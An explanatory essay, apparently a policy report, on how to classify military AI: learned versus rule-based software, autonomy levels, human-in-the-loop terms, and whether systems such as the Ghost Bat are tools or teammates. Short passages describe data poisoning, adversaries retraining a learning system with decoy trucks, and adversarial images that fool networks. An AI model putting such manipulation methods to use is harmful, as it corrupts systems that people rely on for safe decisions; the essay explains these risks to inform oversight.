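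Wood and colleagues point out that 800,000 frames amount to only 9.25 hours of film at cinema speed, or 3.7 hours at the 60 frames per second common in computer programs. They question whether that is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles and probably kill the people inside. They are right to be sceptical of the number, but hours of footage are also a poor measure because, as they concede, the developers probably chose the frames with care. A few thousand pictures of different vehicles in different weather could be more useful than hours of one tank on a test range. The claim would be more informative if it included how varied the images were and the error rate on vehicles that were not among them.

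South Korea completed the Cheonggeom missile's final certification test on 10 March 2026, and the agency said that the missile hit the target accurately, according to Janes (2026). The test checked whether mass-produced missiles perform as well as those built during development, as The Asia Business Daily's *Cheonggeom Air-to-Ground Missile to Enter Mass Production in Q2* explains. A missile could therefore pass the test and still fail to recognise a camouflaged vehicle.

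In reinforcement learning, the software, usually called an agent, learns from rewards rather than labelled answers. It tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward when things go well, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. In self-play, the agent's opponents are versions of itself, so they improve as it does. The German defence company Helsing (2025) says it trained its air-combat agent Centaur this way, and that Centaur gains "decades" of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours. If "decades" means 20 years, that is about 7,300 times faster than real time, presumably because many simulations run at once.

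An agent trained in a simulator can learn the wrong behaviour if the simulator is inaccurate. If simulated missiles turn too slowly, for example, the agent may learn an escape manoeuvre that gets a real aircraft shot down. A badly chosen reward can also teach the wrong behaviour. Rewarding an agent only for destroying enemy aircraft would not train it to bring its own aircraft home.

Test flights are therefore more informative than the number of simulated years. In May and June 2025 Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested Centaur in a Gripen E fighter against another Gripen with a human pilot. Helsing says that Centaur had full control of the aircraft's manoeuvres, that a safety pilot could take over at any time, and that Centaur gave the pilot commands to fire. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports instead that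 two of the three flights were "conducted via a simulator" and that in the other a pilot followed the agent's commands. The accounts may be compatible if the simulator supplied the opponent and the pilot followed only the commands to fire, but neither makes this clear. The discrepancy matters because flying an aircraft is quite a different task from advising its pilot.

The testers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off command-and-control data, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025). This is a better test than repeating one rehearsed encounter. Helsing also claims that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" to control aircraft in complex missions, but its announcement doesn't give the number of engagements or their outcomes, so the claim is unverified for now. Saab has since flown its own agent, also trained in simulation,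 in a Gripen E, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*.

### Learning before deployment and learning in use

Machine-learning systems usually do not keep changing in the field, although the common description "systems that learn" suggests that they do. Developers can train a model, fix its weights and install it, after which it learns nothing more. A single-use missile such as the Cheongeom would have little use for learning in flight.

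After the flights in June 2025, Saab's team planned to analyse the data and train Centaur further before flying it again. When a system learns between uses in this way, people decide when it learns and can test the new version first. However, the Centaur that flew later in the year may have differed a good deal from the one described in the press release.

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, needed the same kind of update. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, describes the episode in an April 2026 paper that urges Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions. Maven's image recognition was originally trained on data that reflected the American war in Afghanistan. It was not much help when the US military tried to use it to monitor refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, and the programme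 had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

Learning in use means that a system adjusts its own weights while it operates. It could adapt to new camouflage within hours, without waiting for headquarters. But two initially identical machines would gradually diverge, and test results from either one would become a less reliable guide to how both behave. An enemy could also teach the system something false, for example by repeatedly driving trucks past it until it treats them as harmless. ARI warns about a slower version of this, called data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the training data before deployment.

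The makers of Cheongeom and Centaur do not claim that their systems learn in use. West and colleagues want army units to update a robot within 24 to 48 hours, which would still be learning between uses but would leave much less time for testing.

### Hybrids

Even the radar classifier was partly rules-based, because people chose the 90 percent cut-off. Many military systems combine the two kinds of software more deliberately. Usually, a learned model interprets the sensor data, and written rules determine what happens next.

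Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform that combines data from satellites, radars and other sources, uses both machine learning and rules. Wood and colleagues explain that learned models find objects such as vehicles in the images. By Palantir's account, users can then write their own rules for when the software should alert them. For example, an officer might ask for an alert if more than ten vehicles gather near a certain bridge. The officer can read and change that rule, but not the model that identifies vehicles.

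For the warship, a hybrid rule might permit automatic fire only if the classifier's output is at least 90 percent, the object is not sending a friendly identification signal, and the captain has switched on automatic mode. This rule would prevent the ship from firing on the very fast friendly jet, as long as the jet's transponder works.

Rules of this kind depend on the learned part of the system more than they appear to. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine a surveillance drone that people have forbidden, before the mission, to fly low over civilians. The drone can obey only if it recognises civilians. If its image recognition misses five people in every hundred, it will fly low over those five, and its log will record no violation. The same would be true of a rule against firing at ambulances.

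A single label for the whole machine would hide a mix of software types. An "AI-powered missile", for example, could have a seeker that uses a trained network, while its steering, fuse and firing conditions all follow written rules. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, want people to specify which of a system's functions are autonomous. A useful description would also name the kind of software in each component and identify the component whose output the others rely on.

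A combination can also have faults that neither part has by itself. Suppose the classifier's output for a real missile flickers between 88 and 93 percent as the radar picture changes. The classifier is working reasonably well and the rule is clear, but together they would switch the ship's defences on and off several times a second unless someone adds another rule, for instance that the output must stay above 90 percent for half a second. At 240 metres per second, the missile covers another 120 metres in that time.

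### Language models and agents

Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are machine-learning AI. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, then train them further to give answers that people find useful. They differ from the radar classifier mainly in the range of their inputs and outputs. The classifier takes three numbers and returns a probability, whereas a language model can take and return almost any text.

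An agent built on a language model can also act. The surrounding software lets the model call other programs, feeds the results back to it, and repeats this until the task is finished. An agent asked to plan a supply run might look up the weather, query a road database and draft an order, although nobody wrote down that sequence. The agent is also a hybrid, because people write the code that determines which programs the model can call.

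Developers and users steer language models with instructions in ordinary words, such as "never recommend a hospital as a target". Such an instruction reads like a written rule, but the model's response to it depends on what the model learned in training, and it may fail on an unusual phrasing. Conventional code would instead check each target against a list of hospitals and block any match. If the prohibition matters, it should also be in the surrounding code, which then needs a reliable list of hospitals.

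Public evidence of language models in military operations is recent and mostly second-hand. Citing newspaper reports, ARI says that US forces used Claude in the 2026 raid in Venezuela against Nicolás Maduro and in the war with Iran, through the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It also cites reports that automated targeting allowed a faster rate of strikes in Iran than people alone could have sustained.

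These reports don't establish that Claude chose any targets. Maven also uses image recognition, which has been finding objects in drone footage since long before the system had a language model, and ARI's account doesn't separate what each part contributed. Using Claude in Maven could mean summarising intelligence reports or ranking targets, which carry very different risks. Vendors mostly advertise the lower-risk uses. Wood and colleagues mention briefings, draft reports and explanations for analysts, and MetaConstellation lets users ask it questions in plain English.

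Based on public information, the language model in Maven is best classified as a learned component of a decision-support system. An agent permitted to send orders to drones would be classified differently, even if it used the same model.

### Are written rules predictable and learned ones opaque?

ARI bases much of its case on a contrast between old and new software. It describes the US air defence systems Aegis and Patriot as running simple if–then code, whose behaviour engineers can in principle specify completely and trace after an accident. It argues that machine-learning systems behave unreliably outside the conditions they were trained for, and fail without warning. For example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston may do badly on images of Russia or Germany.

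There is good evidence that neural networks make errors nobody would have predicted from looking at the networks. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a lion so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, but the software labelled it a library. In another, researchers produced images that were meaningless to people but that software classified as familiar objects with over 99 percent confidence.

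ARI's own history of the Patriot makes the first half look weaker. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The US Army then had units keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The change triggered an automatic engagement that brought down a second friendly aircraft. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. As far as ARI's account shows, the software followed its rules. An engineer with the code and enough time could have predicted the result, but the director did not.

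Large sets of rules can also produce behaviour their programmers did not expect. With 50 yes-or-no conditions there are about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and checking a million of them every second would take nearly 36 years. Engineers can prove some properties without trying every case, but each new exception can still interact with old ones in ways nobody considered. Some hand-written software is also random by design. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that an algorithm may pick between options at random to escape an endless loop or shorten a search, so the same input can lead to different behaviour. They add that designers rarely use such algorithms where a failure could kill someone.

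Learned software is often repeatable. Once developers fix its weights, an ordinary neural network always gives the same output for the same input. ARI relies on this when it warns that an adversary can study a model and design inputs to fool it, which would be much harder if the model behaved erratically. But people have no way to foresee the output without running the model.

A reviewer can check a learned model by hand if it is small. The radar classifier has only three weights and a constant, so anyone with a calculator can work out that an object flying straight at the ship at a height of 250 metres will be classified as a missile above roughly 392 metres per second. A careful reviewer could have found the danger to the fast jet before any jet took off. This model is easier to check than 50 interacting rules would be.

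The number of inputs and interactions in the software is therefore a better guide to its predictability than whether its rules were written by people or learned from data. The popular contrast between the two still works as a rule of thumb, because militaries use machine learning mostly for tasks such as recognising objects in images, where only large models that nobody can interpret do well. ARI is also right that written rules are easier to investigate after an accident. Investigators can usually find the line of code responsible, whereas in a large network the cause may be spread over millions of weights.

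### "Automated" and "autonomous"

Some writers use "automated" for complex rules-based systems and reserve "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) describe this usage in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* but don't defend it, and they note that in practice there is no clear division.

The problem with this usage, as the Harpy illustrates, is that a weapon can attack without a person's approval even if it doesn't use machine learning. The Dutch Goalkeeper, a naval gun that defends ships against missiles, can fire by itself, according to van Diggelen and colleagues. Its design dates from the Cold War, so it almost certainly relied on written rules from the start. Navies use this mode against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. The restricted setting makes the gun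 acceptable there, but it would be just as autonomous in a crowded harbour.

The reverse also happens. A trained network that sorts photographs for an analyst is learned software, but it can't attack anything.

ARI runs into this difficulty within a single paper. It defines "automated" as using a deterministic algorithm, as distinct from the various degrees of autonomy. Yet it cites Aegis and Patriot as proof that weapons with autonomous functions have existed for decades, since both can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot. It also describes both systems as deterministic if–then code. By its own definition they would be merely automated, and Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, would fall outside a debate about autonomous weapons.

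The distinction has some use, because people need a word for machines whose behaviour is hard to foresee. Boulanin and Verbruggen quote a version by Andrew Williams, nearly identical to the British Ministry of Defence's, in which an autonomous system understands a higher-level intent and chooses among alternative courses of action. But this doesn't match the divide between rules-based and machine-learning software either. A rules-based planner can choose among alternatives, as the Meteor does with routes, and a network trained only to recognise tanks makes no plans.

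If a treaty or procurement rule defined "autonomous" weapons as those that learn, a manufacturer could avoid it by building a weapon that follows written rules but still selects its own targets. It is safer to describe the type of software and the human role separately, for example by calling the Patriot a rules-based system that can engage targets without a person's approval when its crew allows it.

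## Levels of autonomy: how much the machine does without a person

Analysts use phrases such as "human in the loop", numbered scales, and labels such as "automatic" and "autonomous" to describe how much a machine does without a person. This can vary within a single system. A Patriot crew, for example, can choose whether the battery waits for a soldier's approval before firing, without changing its code.

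### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) gives the usual definitions of a human's place in it. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for a person before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine carries on by itself while a person watches and can intervene if it fails. With a human out of the loop, the machine carries on by itself and nobody can intervene.

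The difference between a human "in" the loop and a human "on" the loop matters when the person does nothing. If the operator of an anti-missile gun faints, the gun won't fire if he was in the loop but will if he was on it. Politicians and officials therefore give these phrases a lot of importance, sometimes too much. They often cite a US policy requirement for a human in the loop, but according to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, no such requirement exists.

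Torossian and colleagues object that the phrases "in the loop" and "out of the loop" relate "an unspecified human" to "an unspecified decision loop". Real operations involve several people and several loops, some of which run while engineers are still designing the machine. An officer who launches a Harpy has decided to attack radars in a certain area, but nobody approves the dive onto a particular radar. The same attack can therefore be accurately described as having a person in the loop or out of it, depending on which decision is meant.

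The much older ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, makes finer distinctions and became the standard reference for later work on automation. In the version usually quoted, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 the computer acts first. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, but does so only if asked at level 8. At level 9 it tells the person only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

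The boundary between "in" and "on" the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. The scale combines advice, permission and reporting in a single ranking, although a machine could offer no advice and still report everything it does. Sheridan and two colleagues later split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each with its own degree of automation. This division suits software like Lavender, which automates much of the analysis and none of the action.

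### A cargo drone at six levels

Torossian and colleagues propose six levels, adapted from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International for classifying self-driving cars. The levels depend mainly on who carries out the task, who monitors the surroundings, and who takes over when something unexpected happens. The last column below applies them to the cargo drone.

| Level | Who executes | Who monitors | Who takes over | The cargo drone |
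|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Remotely controlled | Operator | Operator | Operator | A pilot steers by camera and releases the load. An alarm may warn of power lines. |
| 1: Operator assistance | Operator and system | Operator | Operator | The drone holds its height and speed. The pilot does the rest. |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Operator | Operator | The drone flies the route and lowers the load while the pilot watches for trouble. |
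| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Operator | The drone looks out for obstacles itself, and calls the pilot if a truck blocks the drop-off point. |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System | If the pilot doesn't answer, the drone picks another clearing or flies home. It can do this only in some conditions, such as daylight and light wind. |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | The drone does all this in any conditions, at least as well as a pilot could. |

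The first two steps save less labour than they seem to, because even at level 2, where the drone does all the flying, the pilot has to keep watching. He can do something else only at level 3, when the drone takes over the monitoring. The new danger is that he may have to return to the controls without knowing what has been happening. If he needs ten seconds to understand the situation, a drone flying at 20 metres per second will have covered 200 metres. Torossian and colleagues add that the operator may be able to override a level 3 system, but he would have to be watching to know that an override was needed.

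Level 4 matters more to an army than to a car owner, because enemies jam radio links. If a level 3 drone loses its link, no operator can take over, while a level 4 drone can respond on its own, even if only by turning back.

Level 5 differs from level 4 in the range of conditions the drone can handle. It is also the only level with a standard of performance. The lower levels depend on who does the work, not how well it is done, so a level 4 drone that loses half its loads is still at level 4.

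The top two levels also don't specify whether a person can stop the machine, so a level 4 drone could have a human on the loop or out of it. Torossian and colleagues suggest subdividing these levels by whether the system has an override switch, and perhaps by how well it can explain its choices.

### Two levels on one flight

Suppose the drone navigates at level 4, so it steers around a storm and flies home on its own if the link fails. But for the delivery, it finds the clearing, hovers, and waits for an operator to look through the camera and approve the release. The delivery is at level 2, because the system executes it while a person monitors the surroundings. An army might well choose this arrangement because a crate dropped on a soldier could kill him, while a detour only uses some battery.

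No single number describes the drone's autonomy well. The average, level 3, would wrongly imply that the drone checks the clearing by itself and relies on the operator to rescue it in flight. The lower number would imply that someone has to watch the whole journey, and the higher one that nobody has to watch the crate come down.

Even "level 2" for the delivery doesn't show whether the drone needs approval to release its load. Torossian and colleagues explain that the monitoring column covers both an operator who decides the next step at crucial points and one who overrides the system when something goes wrong. A drone that waits for approval and one that releases its load unless the operator stops it could therefore both be at level 2. The loop phrases are vague, but they do capture this important difference.

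The Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy v2.0* (2022) classifies a platform as fully autonomous only if all its sub-systems are autonomous and an autonomous supervisor controls them. A car that can park itself doesn't qualify if the driver decides when to park. The cargo drone isn't fully autonomous by this rule either, which sounds right. But a robot that chose and shot its own targets would also fail the test if a soldier had to drive it into position, even though the shooting is what most people worry about. The 2018 edition more usefully recommends considering how much a person contributes, how much discretion the machine has, and which part of the system is automated.

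### Three variables under one word

Scharre and Horowitz (2015) report in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, abandoned levels of autonomy in 2012. They blame the confusion about autonomy on people using the word for three different things.

Autonomy varies along three dimensions. The first is the command relation between person and machine, described by the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The second is the machine's sophistication. People tend to call simple devices such as tripwires and toasters "automatic". Some writers call more complex, rule-based machines "automated" and reserve "autonomous" for still more sophisticated machines that are less predictable. The third is the kind of decision that people delegate. A landmine and a toaster both work through a simple mechanical switch and leave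 people out of the loop once set, but people delegate very different decisions to them.

A single attack involves many such decisions. Scharre and Horowitz list finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, aiming, choosing which target to engage and in what order, timing the shot, homing in, and detonating. When a missile homes in on a ship its crew selected, the last two are automated. A missile that also selects the ship automates a much weightier decision, though it may need no less supervision, and an observer could hardly tell the two missiles apart in flight.

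A single number for an aircraft's autonomy would hide differences between the decisions involved in one flight. In 2015, Scharre wrote, an aircraft without communications could already strike fixed targets that people had programmed in advance, but striking targets of opportunity would require a human in the loop. Judging whether a truck is military is a very different decision from flying to a set of coordinates.

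For similar reasons, Scharre calls "full autonomy" a meaningless term. Even a machine that nobody can contact has a mission and limits set by people, and no machine could perform every military task. He suggests asking instead whether a system has enough autonomy for the job at hand. That seems right for whole machines, but "fully autonomous" can still describe a single function if nobody can intervene while the machine performs it.

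Scharre also says that the three variables are independent. Any command relation could logically go with any decision and any degree of sophistication, but in practice the variables affect one another. An army will probably be slower to let crude software make a difficult decision unsupervised, and a supervisor's power to intervene is of little use if the machine finishes before he can react. Sophistication is also the hardest variable to define. Scharre sees no clear boundaries along it, and his 2015 example of a rule-based machine, the self-driving car, now relies heavily on learned networks.

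### The vacuum cleaner problem

The Australian Army's 2018 strategy classified machines as automatic, autonomic or autonomous. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems for the Land Domain*, a 2020 submission to the Australian Defence Force's planning for robotic and autonomous systems, Milani found these labels "difficult to specify clearly". He thought they focused too much on how a machine achieves its autonomy and too little on which tasks it takes over. The paper is on the Army's website, but it is Milani's own argument and not Army policy.

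Milani's example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. It follows fairly standard rules and mostly reacts to what it meets, so judged by how it works, it would rank low. But it copes with a changing room and needs very little attention from its owner, and Milani calls it "a highly autonomous floor cleaner".

In *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Vine (2020) tried to fix the scheme for the whole Australian Defence Force, and he lists Milani's paper among his references. He defines an automatic system as one that responds to stimuli by deterministic rules. An autonomic system performs tasks that people define, within guidelines, and responds probabilistically. An autonomous system works out for itself which tasks will achieve a goal. Remote-controlled systems rank below all three.

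Vine's main improvement was to put the human role on a separate axis. This axis runs from full human control, through human in the loop and human on the loop, to "human starts the loop", where a person sets the limits and the machine finishes without further help. An air defence system in self-defence mode can then be classed as automatic and still have a human on the loop. The Roomba remains awkward to classify because Vine's chart appears to put it among the autonomic systems, although a machine that follows simple rules sounds automatic by his definition. He warns that the placements are only his opinion.

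He was not sure that any fully autonomous system existed. The closest he could find was AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games at a high level within four hours. It is at the top of his technical axis but can only play those games.

The Army's 2022 strategy adopted Vine's scheme but merged its two axes back into one. It pairs each label with a single human role, and "automatic" is paired with a person who monitors and intervenes. A landmine no longer fits any category, because it is completely automatic and nobody monitors it. The strategy also calls this monitoring role "human in the loop", whereas Scharre calls a person who monitors and can intervene "on the loop". An Australian and an American officer could therefore agree that a weapon must have a human in the loop but disagree about whether it must wait for that person before firing.

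### Milani's alternative

Milani also borrows from J3016, but his six levels are for armed ground robots, and he specifies separately who controls movement, tactical decisions, targeting and recovery from failure. At level 2, the robot finds its own way over short distances and locates a target, a person approves the attack, and the robot fires. At level 3, it may fire whenever the target meets conditions that people set beforehand. At level 4, a person specifies only the mission, and the robot arranges the tactical tasks itself. Level 5 extends this to all scenarios. Milani defines an autonomous weapon as one that can fire without a person directly approving each engagement, so levels 0 to 2 of his "AWS levels" don't describe autonomous weapons.

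The most practical columns give the number of machines one person can oversee and how often that person must attend to them. At level 2, an operator has fewer than five robots and attends to them every few minutes. By level 4, the operator oversees "teams of teams" and the interval is hours. These are Milani's estimates and he reports no trials behind them, but planners can still use them. He imagines a section of eight people in which up to half control about 20 robots between them, and he expects that someone supervising five will be able to do little else. If each robot needs 20 seconds of attention every two minutes, for example, five of them take up 100 seconds out of every 120.

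Milani's scheme deliberately leaves out how the software works and how well it has to perform. He accepts that a single system may mix levels, so reading across his columns is more informative than quoting the number at the start of the row. A robot that drives itself for hours but needs approval for every shot is at level 4 for movement and level 2 for targeting, and a commander needs to know both.

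### A level is neither a kind of AI nor a role

A pressure mine seems to reach level 4 on the Dutch scale, because it carries out its task, monitors its surroundings through a pressure plate, and has no operator to take over if something unexpected happens. That would place it above a drone with a trained vision network that alerts its pilot when the drop-off point looks wrong. Torossian and colleagues could reply that a mine doesn't handle the unexpected, since it explodes under a farmer as readily as under a soldier. In that case the scale has no level for the mine, even though it runs unsupervised on one written rule after someone buries it.

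The Australian Army says higher levels of platform autonomy will generally require more sophisticated AI. This is true if the task and the surroundings stay the same. For example, taking a cargo drone from level 2 to level 4 over the same forest would require better software, because the drone would have to detect what the pilot used to notice. The relationship doesn't hold between different tasks, as the mine and the Roomba show.

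A very sophisticated machine can also have a low level of autonomy. An uncrewed aircraft might fly beside a fighter, predict what the pilot will do next, propose a way to split an enemy formation, and revise the plan when she turns the other way. Some writers would call it a teammate, but it is still at level 2 if her orders are to approve every manoeuvre and every shot. The Roomba, by contrast, cleans the floor alone, though nobody thinks of it as a partner. If the pilot's commander dropped the approval rule and left the monitoring to the aircraft, it would be at level 3 with the same software and the same way of adapting to her.

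## Tool or teammate: sorting by the machine's place beside people

A tool is a system that a person directs and that does not help set or adjust the plan. A teammate is a system that people treat as an interdependent partner and that adapts to them and takes initiative towards a shared goal. By these definitions, the Roomba is a tool and the pilot's uncrewed companion might be a teammate. Human-machine teaming means arranging people and machines so that each depends on the other's work.

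This definition of a teammate includes both what the machine does and how people treat it. A robot could pass an engineer's test of whether it adapts to a squad without the soldiers thinking of it as one of them, so applying the definition also requires asking the soldiers.

### Five marks of a teammate

A scouting robot that travels ahead of an infantry squad would be a teammate if it met five criteria. An evaluator could test each one during an exercise.

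| Mark | Test | A robot that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Change what one side is doing and see whether the other has to adjust | Films a fixed route whatever the squad does |
| Initiative | Leave something useful undone and give no order | Never looks behind a wall unless someone tells it to |
| Two-way communication | Ask what it will do next, then correct it | Streams video but accepts only "go" and "stop" |
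| Adaptation to the partner | Keep the terrain the same and slow the soldiers down | Keeps its speed and leaves them behind |
| Shared goal | Make the ordered route useless for the mission | Follows the route anyway |

Machines can meet all five tests to some extent, some of them with simple rules. A robot programmed to "stay within 50 metres of the slowest soldier" would pass the test of adaptation. Initiative is harder, because the robot needs some idea of what the squad would find useful. The shared goal is probably the hardest, because a robot passes only if the objective people gave it matches the squad's purpose closely enough to guide it when the plan fails. One successful detour doesn't show that the objective will guide it well next time.

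Of the criteria for a teammate, interdependence is the easiest to claim too freely. It should require each side to adjust to the other's work during the task. Otherwise a rifle would count as a teammate, because a soldier and his rifle achieve together what neither could alone.

Researchers often use a weaker definition of a human-autonomy team. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) adopts one from an earlier review, in which at least one person and one autonomous agent pursue an objective and people recognise each as having a distinct role. An autopilot could count as a teammate under this definition if its crew saw it as having its own role.

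### Accountability and a stake in the outcome

A human teammate usually has something to lose and has to answer for their failures. People disagree about whether a machine could be a teammate if it had nothing to lose and didn't have to answer for its failures.

A teammate does not seem to need a stake in the outcome. An intelligence analyst in another country may face no risk from the battle she supports, yet her colleagues still count her as part of the team. A stake is still useful, because it gives a soldier who is about to walk a route a reason to check the map again even if nobody told him to, whereas a robot checks it again only if its design or training leads it to.

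Accountability is harder to give up. The analyst can explain her mistake, lose her post or face a court martial. An army can retrain or scrap a robot, which may fix the fault but doesn't hold the robot accountable. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) notes that the Pentagon's ethics principles make people responsible for the development, use and outcomes of AI. Under that rule, a machine could pass every test in the table and still not be a full member of the team.

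### From equipment to partners

*Trusted Partners*, written by Konaev and colleagues for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes a change in what the US military wants from its machines. Autopilots, missile guidance and missile defences have long done work that would otherwise take human intelligence, but people set their goals, monitored them and authorised lethal force. The military now wants machines that adapt to the state of their human teammates, anticipate those teammates' abilities and intentions, and apply what they have learned to new situations.

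In 2021, Konaev and colleagues called intelligent systems "still largely tools and not true teammates", and their examples support this. In one, soldiers drive the first truck of a supply convoy and uncrewed trucks follow it. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, estimated that this would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. This large benefit requires only that the trucks follow the leader with nobody inside, not that they act as teammates.

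Konaev and colleagues also thought machine-learning systems were mostly too brittle for operations beyond certain kinds of information processing. The improved target recognition in South Korea's Cheongeom missile suggests that this view is out of date, but it doesn't make the missile a teammate.

Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) make a bolder prediction in *From Tools to Teammates*, which the Australian Army's research centre funded. They expect autonomous systems to become as integral to military results as the soldiers beside them, and so to become team members "in a functional sense". But being integral is not enough to make a system a teammate, since radios are already integral to almost everything an army does and are still tools.

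Neads and colleagues interviewed 17 serving officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian, and found more caution. Many saw teaming as a way for machines to make people better at fighting, and one said that the human stays in charge "with machines doing the bidding", which describes a tool. They generally preferred to talk about "optimisation" rather than "replacement", and some worried that soldiers would be left with whatever jobs were too awkward to automate. Several also said the army takes its identity from close combat on foot, which robots might take over. The interviews show that these attitudes exist among officers, but the sample is too small to show how common they are.

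### What teammates would do to command and control

Command is an officer's lawful authority over forces, and control is the work of managing what those forces do. Neads and colleagues list three benefits that militaries expect from using autonomous software in this work. It could sift more information than a headquarters staff can read, speed up the cycle of deciding and acting, and let a headquarters disperse so that one missile can't destroy it.

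The Australian Defence Force also wants to separate command from control. The commander would still set the direction, but whichever unit or "system agent" was best placed at that moment would coordinate the fight. For example, a drone that spots an enemy column might coordinate the nearby guns until a patrol gets a better view.

The choice between tool and teammate would matter most where software managed people. Neads and colleagues describe integrating staff officers and software "on equal terms". But if the software sent a patrol into a minefield, the army would want someone to answer for it, and only a person could. It would need to decide beforehand who is responsible each time control passes to a machine.

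The army they studied was far from having this problem. Its battle management software came from Israel and its radios from the United States, and they were difficult to integrate. Officers complained of relying on email and Microsoft Excel. Below brigade level, digital radios could realistically carry only about 2 kilobytes a second except at very short range, so a one-megabyte photograph would take more than eight minutes to send. One officer said that when executing an operation, "fighting by voice is the only way". A robot on such a network would do badly on two-way communication, however good its software was.

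These interviews are about five years old, and the army was already reorganising how it bought such equipment. But the problem they reveal is more general, because a machine's ability to act as a teammate depends partly on the network that connects it to everyone else.

### The Ghost Bat

Collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly missions with crewed ones, come closest to the teammate idea in current procurement. They are meant partly to reduce the risk of carrying sensors, weapons and pilot together in one fighter. In Skyborg, a US Air Force programme that Konaev and colleagues describe, cheap drones would fly ahead with the sensors, and commanders could accept losing some of them to protect the rest.

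Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which its Australian subsidiary develops with the Royal Australian Air Force, is an early example. On 8 December 2025 a Ghost Bat launched an air-to-air missile at a target drone, according to Defense News' *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones* (2026). An F/A-18F fighter supplied the targeting data, and an E-7A Wedgetail early-warning aircraft provided command and control. A year later Boeing announced the Ghost Bat's first strike on a ground target, with a small guided bomb, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026).

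In the missile test, the Ghost Bat did the flying and released the weapon, while crewed aircraft supplied the target data and directed the mission. Defense News doesn't specify who gave permission to fire, but nothing in its account suggests the Ghost Bat chose the target. The fighter pilot may not have been in charge of the Ghost Bat. In an earlier demonstration, two Ghost Bats flew in formation with a Wedgetail, a converted airliner, "acting as a quarterback", so their closest human partners may have been the crew at its consoles.

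The division of work can also change from one mission to the next. The aircraft can fly a pre-programmed mission without an operator, or someone on the ground or in another aircraft can direct it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Boeing pokazał nowego Ghost Bata. Ten dron może zmienić sposób prowadzenia wojen*, a Polish newspaper report on a larger version that Boeing showed in Berlin. Its open software lets each customer adjust its level of autonomy, so two air forces could give the same aircraft quite different roles.

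In late 2026 the Ghost Bat had not yet entered service. As of February, Australia was testing eight of the first version and had ordered ten later ones, which it wanted operational by 2028. A factory in Queensland was due to start operating in 2027. The government was considering a fleet with at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, and wanted each Ghost Bat to cost a tenth as much as a crewed combat aircraft. In the United States, Anduril's Fury and General Atomics' Gambit family are competitors.

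### Is it a wingman?

The Ghost Bat was originally called the "Loyal Wingman", and the trade website Airforce Technology still lists it under that name in *Loyal Wingman Unmanned Aircraft System, Australia*. A human wingman flies beside a leader, watches for threats the leader has missed, and follows the leader's plan. The wingman can also warn that the plan is bad, refuse an unlawful order, and take over if the leader is shot down.

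"Wingman" describes the Ghost Bat's position and part of its job well, because the drone flies with other aircraft and carries sensors and weapons for them. The missile test also showed some interdependence, because the drone needed the fighter's data and the fighter's crew used the drone's missile. Glen Ferguson, who runs the programme at Boeing, says such aircraft are "not replacement aircraft", which fits the idea of partners with different strengths.

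The public accounts offer little evidence for the other marks. They don't describe a Ghost Bat proposing a different plan, noticing that a pilot was overloaded, or pursuing the mission's purpose after its orders stopped making sense. It may be able to do some of this, since Boeing has reasons to keep the details quiet. Australian Defence Magazine calls the aircraft "autonomous" in the bombing test, but the word could refer to the flying alone. Australian Aviation's *Ghost Bat executes first successful air-to-ground bomb attack* (2026) presents the same test as evidence of precision strike, which concerns the weapon and the aircraft rather than cooperation.

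The price target also suggests a different relation from the one in the name, because an air force wants these aircraft to be cheap partly so that it can afford to lose them. Commanders also send people on dangerous missions, but they don't choose human wingmen for being cheap to replace. For now, "wingman" is a fair description of where the Ghost Bat flies, but as a description of how it relates to the pilot, the word is mostly advertising. "Collaborative" has a similar problem, because it makes collaboration part of the category's name when each aircraft would have to demonstrate it.

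### Intended, assigned and perceived roles

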